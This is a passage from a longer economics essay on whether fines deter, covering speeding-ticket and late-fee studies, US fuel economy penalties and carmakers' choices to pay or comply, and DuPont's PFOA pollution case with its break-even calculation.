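Speed cameras let researchers follow far more people, for far longer, than a laboratory does. In *Learning from Law Enforcement*, Dušek and Traxler (2020) used camera records from the Czech Republic that covered more than a million cars over several years. They compared drivers just above the speed that triggers a ticket with drivers just below it, who were presumably similar in other respects, and also tracked how drivers' behaviour changed after a ticket arrived. Both methods showed that after a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and the rate of re-offending by 70%. Drivers responded immediately and showed no sign of returning to their old habits two years later.

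The size of the fine made little difference. In Hertie School's *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*, Traxler said that drivers who had paid €35 were as likely to comply afterwards as those who had paid €70. That is hard to reconcile with Becker's rule, but it makes sense if drivers learned that the cameras work. A driver who had thought the chance of a ticket was close to zero now had good reason to raise that estimate, whatever the fine.

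If paying a fine made people feel entitled to repeat the offence, these drivers would probably have kept speeding. But they may never have felt much obligation to slow down on an empty road, so the fine had little sense of obligation to weaken. They were also caught by a camera, whereas the daycare parents saw the teachers every afternoon.

Video-rental shops are a closer comparison, since the late fee was a small, familiar charge for keeping something too long. *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior* (Haselhuhn, Pope and colleagues, 2012) followed customers over time and tried to separate the effect of paying a fine from the effect of what customers learned from it. Paying made customers more punctual even after accounting for what they had learned, and large fines had more effect than small ones. In an early analysis of rental records, paying a late fee reduced the chance of another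 on the next visit by 19%, but the effect wore off quickly. The response to speeding tickets lasts longer, plausibly because drivers remember where the cameras are, while the annoyance of paying a late fee fades.

In Norway, by contrast, a fine does seem to have backfired. Hospitals there sometimes have to keep patients who are ready to leave because no care home has taken them in, which is known as bed-blocking. One large hospital fined the owners of care institutions for these delays. When the boundaries between its catchment area and another large hospital's changed, some care providers moved to a hospital without fines. Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues (2010), in *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?*, found that bed-blocking fell after the move.

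A daily fine below the cost of a care place gives the owner little reason to hurry, but having no fine should give even less. Something other than money must have been keeping the owners from delaying, and Holmås and colleagues explained the result as crowding out. But the evidence comes from only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways, such as how well their staff worked with the care homes. The offenders were also institutions, so the result may not apply to parents or drivers.

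### Fines that go unpaid

Parents in Haifa found the fine on their monthly bill, so paying it took no separate decision. A driver who gets a ticket in the post can ignore it. If q is the probability that a driver who gets a ticket actually pays, and non-payment has no other consequence, Becker's rule becomes

g > p × q × f.

A larger f can then lower q, so in principle the expected penalty might hardly rise. *Fines, nonpayment, and revenues* (Traxler and Dušek, 2025) measured this effect for speeding tickets. A 10% higher fine reduced the share of drivers who paid on time by 1.2 percentage points, but revenue still rose by about 9%. Each extra dollar of fine brought in about 60 cents within 15 days. Most of the missing 40 cents was owed by drivers who would have paid late, or not at all, even at the lower fine.

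An earlier estimate by Dusek, Pardo and Traxler (2020) was nearly twice as large, at 2.3 points for a 10% rise in the fine. They also randomly varied the wording of 80,000 speeding tickets. Stressing only the deadline had no effect, but stressing the penalties for late payment made drivers more likely to pay, by about as much as cutting the fine by 4 to 9% would have.

A change in how fines are administered can affect payment and reoffending quite differently. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (2024) used random delays in sending out speeding tickets. When a ticket went out four or more weeks after the offence, the rate of timely payment fell by 7 to 9%. Yet speeding fell sharply after both prompt and late tickets, with no robust difference between them. An authority that looked only at unpaid fines would wrongly conclude that late tickets had failed to deter. A daycare centre could as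 easily make the opposite mistake, concluding that its fine works because every parent pays it, even though lateness has doubled.

### Where a fine is likely to backfire

These studies can't show how often fines backfire, because researchers chose many of the settings precisely to look for that effect. The studies also test different things. The Czech drivers and video-rental customers already faced a fine before the researchers began to follow them, and those studies measured how people behaved after being fined. Gneezy and Rustichini measured what happened when a fine was first introduced. Of the field studies outside Haifa described here, only the Norwegian one compares behaviour with and without a fine, and it found that the fine backfired. Its finding is a reason not to dismiss the original result just because surveys failed to reproduce it.

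Still, it seems unusual for a fine to increase an offence overall. For that to happen, people must have been holding back for reasons other than money, and the fine must be too small to make up for the restraint it removes. Kornhauser's selfish subjects had little such restraint and responded to a fine as Becker would have predicted. The risk of an increase is probably greatest where the two sides know each other and the rule has so far depended on goodwill, especially if whoever imposes the fine also profits from it.

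How the effect changes with the size of the fine is less certain. Some evidence comes from rewards, which can crowd out goodwill in the same way. Wollbrant, Knutsson and Martinsson, in *Extrinsic rewards and crowding-out of prosocial behaviour*, studied about 27 million individual decisions in an environmental setting and found an S-shaped response, in which raising a reward could be counterproductive over part of the range. If fines work similarly, a daycare centre that doubles a small fine might see no improvement even if a larger fine would work.

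## US fuel economy penalties: carmakers that paid and carmakers that complied

Since the 1970s, the United States has set a minimum average fuel economy for the new vehicles that each carmaker sells, and until July 2025 it fined companies that fell short, at a published rate. A carmaker could work out its bill in advance, so it had much less to learn from the penalty than the parents in Haifa did. Yet BMW and Mercedes paid year after year, while Ford, General Motors (GM) and Chrysler, facing the same rate, complied for decades, even though complying seems to have cost them more per vehicle than the fine would have.

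### How the bill adds up

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, after the oil crisis, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets and enforces them. They apply to each company's average, so a company can sell inefficient models as long as it sells enough efficient ones. Passenger cars and light trucks, which include minivans and many SUVs, have separate standards.

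The average reflects how much fuel the vehicles would use over the same distance. Suppose a company sells one car that gets 20 miles per gallon (mpg) and one that gets 40. Driving each car 40 miles uses a total of three gallons over 80 miles, so the average is 26.7 mpg, not 30.

NHTSA's *Civil Penalties* (2019) gives the formula for a fleet that falls short:

penalty = rate × shortfall in tenths of an mpg × number of vehicles in the fleet.

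In 2024 the rate was $17 per car for each 0.1 mpg below the standard. Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, a law firm's briefing, gives the example of a company whose 100,000 cars fell short by an average of 1 mpg. The company would have owed $17 million, or $170 for every car in the fleet, including the efficient ones. At $5.50, the rate for most of the period since 1997, the same shortfall would have cost $5.5 million.

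By Cooter's test, this charge looks more like a price than a parking ticket does. It grows with the shortfall and is the same whether a company missed the standard by accident or on purpose. Companies also have to report their averages to NHTSA several times a year, so a shortfall is unlikely to go undetected and the expected penalty is close to the full amount.

Carmakers that beat the standard earn credits they can use to offset shortfalls in other years. From 1990 to 2010, when the standard for cars was 27.5 mpg, a company that averaged 28.5 one year could offset an average of 26.5 in any of the next three, if its sales stayed the same. It could also fall short first and make up the difference within three years, and it owed a fine only if it failed to do so. Since model year 2011, companies have also been able to move credits between their own fleets and buy them from other carmakers.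 According to Sidley, carmakers have covered the vast majority of their shortfalls with credits rather than fines.

### Why companies split three ways

The fullest account of who paid comes from Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*. Each firm in his model sets its prices to maximise

profit from selling vehicles − I × (H + F).

F is the total fine on the firm's cars and trucks. H is the fixed cost of violation, which differs from firm to firm. I is 1 if the firm violates the standard and 0 if it doesn't, so a firm that narrowly misses the standard still bears all of H. A firm can raise its average fuel economy by charging less for efficient models and more for inefficient ones, which changes the mix it sells.

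Let C be the most a firm can earn while meeting the standard, and V the most it can earn while violating it, after the fine but before subtracting H. The firm then does one of three things:

- If its most profitable fleet would meet the standard anyway, it can ignore the rule. Toyota and Honda were in this position.
- If that fleet would fall short and V − H is greater than C, it violates the standard and pays, as BMW and Mercedes did.
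- If that fleet would fall short and V − H is less than C, it meets the standard exactly. It doesn't go further, because each extra improvement would cost it profit. Ford, GM and Chrysler behaved like this.

The compliance records fit these descriptions closely. From 1990 to 2001, Honda's cars beat the standard by an average of 3.96 mpg and Toyota's by 2.46. BMW's and Mercedes's cars missed it every year, by an average of 2.48 and 3.30 mpg. Ford was above it by 0.02 mpg on average, GM by 0.08 and Chrysler by 0.19. These three Detroit firms missed the standard in some years and beat it in others, and their credits almost exactly offset their shortfalls.

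The fine alone can explain why a firm complies if the fine is at least as large as the shadow price, the extra profit per vehicle the firm would make by falling 1 mpg short of the standard. If the shadow price is higher, the firm must have another reason to comply. To find out which was true of the Detroit firms, Jacobsen had to estimate what the standard was costing them.

### What compliance cost in Detroit

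A company struggling to meet the standard has a reason to accept thin margins on its small cars and to price its large ones high, so that it sells fewer of them. Jacobsen looked for this pattern in models sold from 1997 to 2001. He used the dealer's markup on each model as a guide to the total markup, removed the part that demand for the model could explain, and measured how far the rest varied with fuel economy. From this he calculated how much profit each company would lose, per vehicle, if the standard rose by 1 mpg:

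| | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | $52 | $251 |
| Chrysler | $373 | $157 |
| GM | $438 | $264 |

The fine for the same 1 mpg was $50 per vehicle until 1997 and $55 after that, though Jacobsen used $50 throughout in his model. Only the estimate for Ford's cars is close to the fine, and it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The other five estimates are at least three times the $50 fine.

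If GM had let its car fleet slip 1 mpg below the standard, it would have gained up to $438 per car and owed a fine of $50 per car. Jacobsen's totals imply about 3.2 million cars a year, so the net gain could have reached $1.25 billion a year. The true gain would have been smaller, because each further bit of shortfall is worth less than the one before. But even if the marginal value had halved over that 1 mpg, GM would have come out about $900 million ahead. If the estimates are right, GM must have expected a violation to carry a fixed cost of at least that much on top of the fine.

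Jacobsen checked the estimates against how prices changed over time. In years when Ford had a spare credit of 1 mpg about to expire, its compact cars cost about 5% more and its large luxury cars about 10% less than they otherwise would have, as one would expect from a company that normally discounts small cars to meet the standard. Carmakers that always beat the standard or always paid the fine showed little of this pattern. Light trucks showed no clear pattern either, perhaps because the rise of minivans and SUVs had changed that market.

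The economists Soren Anderson and James Sallee reached a far lower figure, less than $20 per car, in a 2011 study that Jacobsen discusses. They looked at a loophole that rewarded companies for building vehicles able to run on ethanol. Carmakers didn't use the loophole as much as they could have, even though it cost very little, which suggests that the standard put little pressure on them. If the shadow price was below $20, a fine of $55 would be enough to explain why the Detroit firms complied, without any fixed cost.

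The two studies covered different conditions, though. Fuel cost about $1.45 a gallon in Jacobsen's data, and buyers wanted large vehicles. When he ran his model with fuel at $3.50, the shadow price fell to zero for Ford's cars and GM's trucks and by more than half for the rest. It is therefore plausible that complying cost Detroit a lot in the late 1990s and fairly little a decade later.

### Why the European luxury makers paid

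At $50 per mpg, BMW's average shortfall cost it about $124 per car and Mercedes's about $165, which are small sums next to the price of a luxury car. Together they had paid about $500 million since 1987. But a small fine isn't enough to make a company pay rather than comply, since GM met the standard even though its shadow price, the marginal cost of complying, was higher than the fine.

Jacobsen suggested that H was lower for European carmakers. A foreign company may be less exposed to environmental lawsuits in the United States. It may also need less political goodwill there than a Detroit firm, which might want help from Congress in a financial crisis or a say in how strict the next standard will be. A reputation for breaking environmental rules probably does less harm to a brand known for fast cars than to a mass-market brand.

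Jacobsen didn't measure any of these things. He assumed that H was large enough to make some carmakers comply and small enough to let others pay the fines, so his model could hardly test that assumption. Another explanation is that luxury carmakers would have found compliance much harder. GM could offset a large saloon by selling more compacts, but Porsche, which fell short by 4.1 mpg on average, sold no compacts.

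I think the difference in fixed costs survives this objection, at least for GM and BMW.

BMW sold far fewer cars in the United States than GM did, so it probably gained less in total from violating the standards. A fixed cost of $900 million would have deterred BMW too.

### Who built the large cars instead

Tightening a standard moves business from companies that treat it as a limit to companies that treat it as a charge. Jacobsen simulated a standard 1 mpg stricter for both cars and trucks. In the simulation, the Detroit firms met it by selling fewer large, powerful vehicles, and other carmakers expanded to serve buyers who still wanted them.

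As a result, the average fuel economy of the European makers' cars fell by 0.10 mpg. Their fines went up, which gave them some reason to sell a more efficient mix, but the extra demand for large cars outweighed that incentive. Toyota and Honda also sold a slightly less efficient mix, since they were far enough above the standard to do so without owing fines.

In the first year of the simulation, profits fell by 4% at Ford, 15% at Chrysler and 21% at GM, and rose by 2% at the European firms and nearly 3% at Honda and Toyota. The companies that had been paying fines gained from a stricter rule, while those that had been complying bore almost the whole cost. Gasoline use still fell, by 0.8% in the first year and 3.4% by the tenth as new cars replaced old ones, but it would have fallen further if the other carmakers hadn't taken up part of the demand.

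### The fight over the rate

Congress originally set the fine at $5 per tenth of an mpg, or $50 per mpg, and NHTSA raised it only once before 2016, to $5.50 per tenth. According to Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, $50 in 1980 had the same buying power as about $145 in 2016. By then, the fine had lost more than 60% of its real value.

In July 2016 NHTSA raised the rate to $14, under a 2015 law that required agencies to adjust their penalties for inflation. Carmakers objected that they had already planned model years 2017 and 2018 around the old rate, and NHTSA agreed to delay the increase until model year 2019. A higher fine would not have disrupted the plans of companies that saw the standard only as a rule they must not break.

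The increase then went back and forth for more than five years, as Harvard EELP's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* (2025) records:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | NHTSA, under the first Trump administration, delays the $14 rate indefinitely |
| April 2018 | A federal appeals court overturns the delay |
| July 2019 | NHTSA issues a rule keeping the rate at $5.50 |
| August 2020 | The court strikes down that rule |
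| January 2021 | NHTSA postpones the increase to model year 2022 |
| April 2022 | NHTSA, under the Biden administration, restores the $14 rate from model year 2019 |

States and environmental groups, including NRDC, sued over each attempt to hold the rate down. A company selling cars in 2019 didn't know until 2022 whether it would owe $55 or $140 per car for each mpg it fell short. By 2024 the rate had reached $17 per tenth of an mpg, or $170 per mpg.

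Meanwhile, Detroit carmakers had started to pay fines. Only Jaguar Land Rover and Volvo had paid them for model years 2012 to 2014. But Stellantis, which now owns Chrysler, paid nearly $400 million for model years 2016 to 2019 and another $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020, and GM paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017. These figures come from Shepardson's Reuters report, *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). Together the two companies account for about two-thirds of the roughly $1.1 billion in fines that Sidley counts for model years 2011 to 2020.

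Jacobsen's model offers a likely reason. From 2012 the standards became stricter each year, so the gain from violating them may have outgrown the fixed cost, as it did in the earlier worked example when the regulator tightened the limit. The fixed cost may also have shrunk, if paying a fine had come to seem ordinary, but there is no direct evidence of that.

In 2023, NHTSA projected that carmakers would pay $14 billion in fines through 2032 under its proposed standards, including $6.5 billion for GM and $3 billion for Stellantis. It adopted milder standards in 2024 and projected fines of no more than $1.83 billion from 2027 to 2031.

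The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had meanwhile begun to regulate carbon dioxide from the same vehicles, which depends on how much fuel they burn. It did not let carmakers pay a fine instead of complying. It would have negotiated each violation separately, and Resources mentions a suggested maximum of $37,000 per vehicle. That risk gave companies a strong reason to improve their fleets whatever NHTSA charged, so it is hard to say how much the increase to $14 achieved. The increase probably mattered most to companies that could satisfy the EPA but not NHTSA, which was possible because the two agencies had different credit rules.

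### The fine as a cap on costs

NHTSA defended the low rate in 2019, calling the penalty "part of a complicated market-based enforcement mechanism" in which a company could improve its vehicles, use its own credits, buy another company's credits or pay the penalty. What a violator paid therefore depended more on the market and its own choices than on the penalty rate. Some companies had planned to pay for part of their shortfall. NHTSA argued that a rate of $14 would force them to pay more, buy more expensive credits or redesign vehicles ahead of schedule, and that buyers would bear much of the cost. Congress had also been cautious, and since 1978 the law had capped the rate at $10 and allowed an increase only if NHTSA found that it wouldn't seriously harm the economy.

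There is a good economic case for this view. A regulator sets standards years ahead without knowing what they will cost to meet. If meeting them turns out to be very expensive, a fine of $55 per mpg means no company has to spend more than $55 per vehicle to gain 1 mpg. The fine also limits the price of credits, since a company that cares only about money won't pay more for a credit than the fine it avoids.

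The appeals court rejected NHTSA's position, ruling that the inflation law did cover this penalty and that NHTSA had reconsidered the increase too late. The ruling did not settle whether $5.50 was a sensible price, which depends on the harm violations cause.

Over 150,000 miles, a car that does 26.5 mpg burns roughly 206 gallons more than one that does 27.5. At the old rate of $55 per mpg, the fine for that difference comes to about 27 cents a gallon, or $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If a tonne does more damage than that, the old rate was too low, even before counting other harms from oil use. At $170 per mpg, the fine comes to about 83 cents a gallon.

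But the fine is charged per mpg, and each extra mpg saves less fuel than the last. Near 50 mpg, a shortfall of 1 mpg wastes only about 61 gallons over the same distance, so a fine of $170 comes to nearly $2.80 a gallon. The same rate can therefore be too low for one standard and too high for another. A gasoline tax charges for each gallon and also gives people a reason to drive less. In the version of Jacobsen's model in which carmakers can improve their technology, saving a gallon through a stricter standard cost about 3.3 times as much as saving it through a tax.

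The cap also failed to protect the companies that most needed it. BMW could stop improving its fleet once the next mpg cost more than $50 per car, while GM, which was unwilling to be a violator, kept going until the next mpg cost $438 per car. The country could have saved the same fuel more cheaply if BMW had done more and GM less. Credit trading, which began after the period Jacobsen studied, allows this because a company can comply by buying credits. A company with a large fixed cost of violation might even pay more for a credit than the fine.

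### Standards without a penalty

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed a budget law that cut the maximum fine for cars and light trucks to $0. The law left the fuel economy standards and the duty to report in force. NHTSA then told carmakers that they would owe nothing for model years from 2022 onward, because it had not yet finalised those penalties. Stellantis had supported the change, saying the standards were "out of sync with the current market reality" (Claims Journal, 2025). The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, called the change a gift to companies that had broken the law.

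In Jacobsen's model, removing the fine sets F to zero but leaves H. Companies that had been paying fines would let their fleets' fuel economy fall further below the standards, while a company with enough to lose from being a violator would still comply. Sidley noted that many public companies have policies requiring them to obey the law whether or not there is a fine, and advised carmakers to consider whether they should keep to the standards.

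The next few months could have tested this, but the government changed the standards as well. NHTSA proposed lowering them in December 2025 and issued the final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), in September 2026. The rule covers model years 2022 to 2031. NHTSA expects it to produce an average of about 34.9 mpg by 2031, compared with 50.4 under the Biden administration's rules and an actual 30.1 in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). Lowering the standards for vehicles already sold can't change how much fuel they use, but it may mean that some companies that fell short no longer count as violators.

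The fine charged carmakers that missed the standard and also rewarded those that beat it, because they could sell credits to the others. These sellers were the first to feel its loss. After July 2025, NHTSA stopped issuing the letters that carmakers need to complete a sale of credits, and said it would resume once it had revised the standards. Rivian, which makes only electric vehicles, had earned 6.5% of its revenue from credits in the first half of the year. *Rivian warns of $100 million revenue hit* reported that the company expected to sell no more credits in 2025 and to lose about $100 million. Tesla cut its forecast of credit revenue by $1.1 billion because of regulatory changes, according to EVXL's *Rivian Faces $100 Million Revenue Loss as Fuel Economy Credit Program Stalls* (2025). An electric vehicle trade group asked a court to make NHTSA issue the letters again. The December proposal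 would have ended trading between carmakers, though Gibson Dunn's *NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards* noted that the credits had already lost their value when the fine was removed.

The change's effect on vehicles is harder to see. Stellantis recorded charges of €14.7 billion in the second half of 2025 to align its plans with customers' preferences and new US emission rules, mostly because it expected to sell far fewer battery-electric cars. But the law that ended the fines also ended tax credits for buying electric cars, and demand had already fallen short of the company's expectations. Carmakers also plan models years in advance, so most vehicles on sale in 2026 were planned before the change.

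Ford, GM and Stellantis all welcomed the lower standards (Associated Press, *Trump admin lowers fuel economy standards. Detroit automakers welcome change*, 2026). O'Neill put GM's expected saving at $20.4 billion through 2031 in *GM Could Be The Biggest Winner Of US Emissions Rules Rollback* (2026). An estimate that large is presumably based on the assumption that GM would otherwise have met the old standards, even with no fine for missing them.

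Environmental groups are preparing to challenge what Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* calls "seemingly inconsequential standards with no penalties". If the fine were all that mattered, neither these groups nor the carmakers would have much reason to care about the level of the standards more than a year after the fine ended. One reason to care is that a later Congress could restore the fine without passing the rest of the law again. A company that had stopped trying to comply would then have only a few years to redesign its vehicles.

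## Pollution fines: the DuPont case and the evidence that enforcement deters

A polluter may be penalized decades later or never, unlike a carmaker that misses the fuel economy standard. The chemical company DuPont released a toxic compound from a plant in West Virginia for about six decades, which eventually cost it more than $1.1 billion. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents released in lawsuits to assess whether polluting had paid off anyway, and concluded that it probably had. But other researchers have found that ordinary fines make paper mills and factories pollute less.

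### What DuPont knew in 1984

DuPont used the compound, PFOA, which its staff called C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon. PFOA is one of the PFAS, a family of thousands of "forever chemicals" that hardly break down in the environment. The Washington Works plant released PFOA into the Ohio River and through smokestacks, and buried it in landfills, from which it leached into wells.

By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that PFOA could kill dogs and built up in the human body. In 1981, DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled PFOA while pregnant, and two had defects in their eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but told neither the authorities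 nor the people living nearby.

In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains around the plant and found PFOA in it. That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn the waste in an incinerator, or keep using it and do nothing. According to a memo on the meeting, replacing PFOA would have put profits of $100 million to $200 million a year at risk, whereas the incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The executives understood that their medical and legal departments wanted to stop using PFOA. They chose to do nothing, and DuPont later more than doubled its PFOA production.

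The same memo recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard. Shapira and Zingales attribute this to the worst findings not having reached everyone present, and they accept that the documents don't show executives consciously deciding to harm people. The company knew that the chemical was toxic, persistent and in the drinking water, but not how many people would fall ill, and it later turned down its own scientists' request for money to find out.

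### The break-even probability

Shapira and Zingales applied Becker's rule to the incinerator, with damage to the company's reputation added to the legal penalty. Doing without the incinerator pays if

cost of the incinerator > π × (L + R),

where π is the probability that the pollution comes to light and leads to a penalty, L is what the company then pays and R is what it loses in reputation. They valued everything as of 1984, because a company can invest money that it doesn't have to pay until later. The incinerator comes to $18.8 million on this basis.

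For L, they assumed that the executives correctly foresaw everything DuPont would pay by 2017. They discounted each payment at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984. The last column below applies that rate to the amounts they list:

| Year | What DuPont paid for | Amount ($ million) | Value in 1984 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Fine from the state of West Virginia | 0.2 | 0.1 |
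| 2005 | Settlement with residents over drinking water | 107 | 15.0 |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | 350 | 49.1 |
| 2005 | EPA settlement for failing to disclose information | 16.5 | 2.3 |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 injury claims | 670.7 | 30.7 |
| | Total | 1,144.4 | 97.2 |

Shapira and Zingales rounded the total to $100 million and set R to zero. Dividing $18.8 million by $100 million gives a break-even probability of about 19%. If the executives thought the chance of having to pay was lower than that, leaving out the incinerator was the profitable choice.

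Almost all of the deterrent came from private lawsuits. The two government penalties were worth only $2.4 million in 1984, about an eighth of the incinerator's cost, so they would not have justified building it even if DuPont had been certain to pay them.

The 19% break-even probability is a rough figure. The $18.8 million is about what the incinerator would cost if it ran for ever, but DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013. Counting only the years until then cuts the cost to about $15 million and the break-even probability to about 16%. With a discount rate of 13.5%, the yield on ten-year government debt in May 1984, the break-even probability would be about 27%. That rate is arguably a better guide to the value of such distant payments. The calculation also assumes that the incinerator would have prevented every later claim, although DuPont had been releasing PFOA since 1951. If it had prevented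 only half of what DuPont paid, the break-even probability would be 38%.

What probability the executives had in mind is unknown. There is no record of them making this comparison, whereas staff at Meta did put one in writing about the company's scam advertising. Shapira and Zingales argue that the true chance was below 19% because four unlikely things had to happen:

- A farming family whose cattle had died reached Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection.
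- Bilott obtained candid emails that DuPont's lawyers had written before they realised that such messages could end up in court.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring without proving that they were already ill.
- Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, paying each person $400 to take part, which linked PFOA to six diseases.

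A perceived chance below 19% is plausible, though the four events don't establish it. If each had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four was 6.25%, but DuPont might have had to pay by some other route. For example, after a 3M employee took concerns to the regulator, the company announced in the early 2000s that it would stop making PFOA. Without the health study, DuPont would probably still have paid something, only less.

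DuPont's choice not to build the incinerator was much worse for society than for the company. Shapira and Zingales estimated the harm at $369 million in 1984 money, about twenty times what the incinerator would have cost. Their estimate counts only the six diseases among 70,000 people in the nearest water districts. Pigou recommended taxes equal to the harm, and such a tax would have given DuPont ample reason to build the incinerator.

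### Delay and secrecy

At a discount rate of 9.8% a year, every seven and a half years of delay halves the present value of a penalty. If DuPont had paid everything ten years earlier, the payments would have been worth $255 million in 1984 instead of $100 million, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of a penalty was below 7.4%. Shapira and Zingales give $746 million and 2.5% for payments made twenty years earlier, though their method produces about $650 million and 2.9%.

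Courts can offset the gain from delay by adding interest to damages, but most award simple interest. Over 33 years at 9.8%, simple interest multiplies a sum by about 4 and compound interest by about 22, so a company that can invest the money in the meantime still gains by stalling. Shapira and Zingales therefore recommend compound interest.

By hiding the pollution, DuPont made a penalty less likely and delayed any that came. An in-house lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down. Staff numbered the copies of a 1994 memo on PFOA's effects, then collected them for shredding. In 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". After tests found PFOA near the plant above the company's own guideline of 1 part per billion, a team that DuPont had set up with the state regulator replaced the guideline with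 one of 150 parts per billion.

This makes it harder to fix the problem with a bigger fine. Becker's case for rare but enormous fines takes the probability of punishment as given, but a company that expects a larger fine has more reason to hide what it's doing. If doubling the penalty leads the company to halve the chance of detection, the expected penalty stays the same.

The fixed loss of reputation from a violation, which probably kept GM within the fuel economy standard, also did little to deter DuPont. A violation can't hurt a company's reputation until people learn of it, and by the time the press took an interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 people on DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news databases for the executives who had sent or received the key documents and found that only the former medical director had been named in connection with PFOA. They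 also cite research showing that companies lose little reputation when they harm outsiders instead of their own customers or investors.

### The bill by 2026

Shortly before DuPont lost the first test trial in 2015, it moved the business that had used PFOA into a new company, Chemours. The costs have kept rising for Chemours, DuPont and Corteva, an agricultural company that also came out of DuPont.

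In August 2025, DuPont, Chemours and Corteva offered New Jersey up to $875 million over contamination from PFAS and other chemicals. State officials valued the deal at over $2 billion, including money to guarantee the clean-up, according to Bloomberg Law's *DuPont, Chemours, Corteva Reach Settlement in NJ PFAS Suit* (2025). In September 2026, the companies agreed to pay North Carolina and 11 local bodies $455 million over 15 years, with Chemours paying half, according to Claims Journal's *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (2026).

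The federal government's first enforcement settlement with a PFAS manufacturer came between the two. EPA (2026) alleges that Chemours released PFAS into three rivers, sometimes without a permit and sometimes in violation of one. *US says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M to settle 'forever chemicals'* (Daly, 2026) lists the main costs: $280 million for clean drinking water, $90 million for a programme to reduce the effects of the discharges and $60 million for pollution controls in West Virginia. The civil penalty is $22.5 million, or 5% of the total of about $450 million. In the agreement that the Justice Department (2026) filed in court, Chemours denies breaking any law.

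These settlements cover several plants and chemicals, so only part of the money can stem from the 1984 decision. If all of it did, and the companies paid the full $1.78 billion at once, the payment would add about $37 million to the 1984 total after discounting at 9.8% over more than forty years. That would lower the break-even probability to about 14%. Each further $1 billion paid in 2024 would add only $24 million.

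### Mills that react to a neighbour's fine

DuPont is one company, and its documents became public only because it lost control of them, so the case can't show how often polluters go undeterred. Studies of whole industries give a better idea of how fines usually affect polluters.

Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from pulp and paper mills in the United States. Earlier researchers had mostly examined whether a plant complied better after being fined. Shimshack and Ward also looked at other mills in the same state, under the same regulator, that had not been fined. They found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year.

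Most of this came from the regulator's reputation. A mill doesn't know how strict its regulator is, and a fine on a neighbour suggests that the regulator is stricter than the mill had assumed. Suppose a mill expects a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine if it breaks its limit, an expected penalty of $5,000. After seeing a neighbour fined, it raises its estimate to 20%, which makes the expected penalty $20,000. Spending $12,000 on maintenance to prevent the violation is now worthwhile, although the size of the fine hasn't changed. The Czech drivers who slowed down after a speeding ticket probably drew a similar conclusion from their own experience.

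The parents in Haifa may have learned the opposite about the daycare owner, so whether a first fine deters may depend on what people expected before it.

About 98% of the mills met their limits for two main pollutants in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction takes violations from roughly two per hundred mills a month to fewer than one. Mills measure and report their own discharges, so some of the improvement could in principle reflect less honest reporting. Even so, such a large response from plants that paid nothing suggests that a fine's deterrent effect is worth far more to regulators than the money it raises.

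That matters because fining is expensive for regulators too. Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that regulators pay for investigations and court cases, and also face pressure from local communities, industry and politicians when they impose sanctions. An agency that can impose only a few fines depends on other companies noticing them.

However, Shapira and Zingales cite a 2023 article by Nathan Atkinson, *Profiting from Pollution*, which found that legal fines do not deter pollution.

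### Fines that rise with each violation

Regulators can also get more deterrence from a limited amount of fines by treating repeat violators more harshly. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA imposes high fines on plants that keep breaking the rules and can designate them high priority violators, which brings closer scrutiny.

Suppose a plant discovers a fault when it causes a violation, and the fault will cause another violation next year unless the plant spends $100,000 on a repair. With a flat fine for each violation, the regulator has to charge at least $100,000 to make the repair worthwhile, so the plant pays $100,000 for the first violation and then repairs the fault. With an escalating fine, the regulator can charge $10,000 for the first violation and $100,000 for the second, so the plant pays $10,000 and then makes the repair. The pollution is the same in both cases, but the plant pays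 a tenth as much in fines under escalation because the threat of the second fine is enough to prompt the repair.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, modelled how plants decide when to invest in pollution controls, knowing that the regulator's response will depend on their record. They then estimated what investment, fines and high priority status cost different plants, using data that covered 107,705 plants, according to a summary by Figueiredo. For most plants, the status was costly even apart from the fines. It therefore acts as a fixed cost of violation that a plant faces only after a bad record.

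Blundell and colleagues used their estimated model to simulate a system without escalation. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep the damage constant, total fines would have to rise by 519%. The EPA never actually stopped escalating, so these figures depend on how well the model captures plants' decisions. But the differences are so large that escalation would still be worth having even if the model were quite inaccurate.

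### Taking back the gain

Since February 1984, three months before DuPont's meeting, the EPA's general policy has been to set civil penalties that take away whatever a violator gained by not complying, plus an amount that reflects how serious the violation was. The gain, which the agency calls the economic benefit, includes costs the violator avoided altogether and the return it earned on money it should have spent sooner. The EPA can then adjust the total for factors such as cooperation, past violations and ability to pay.

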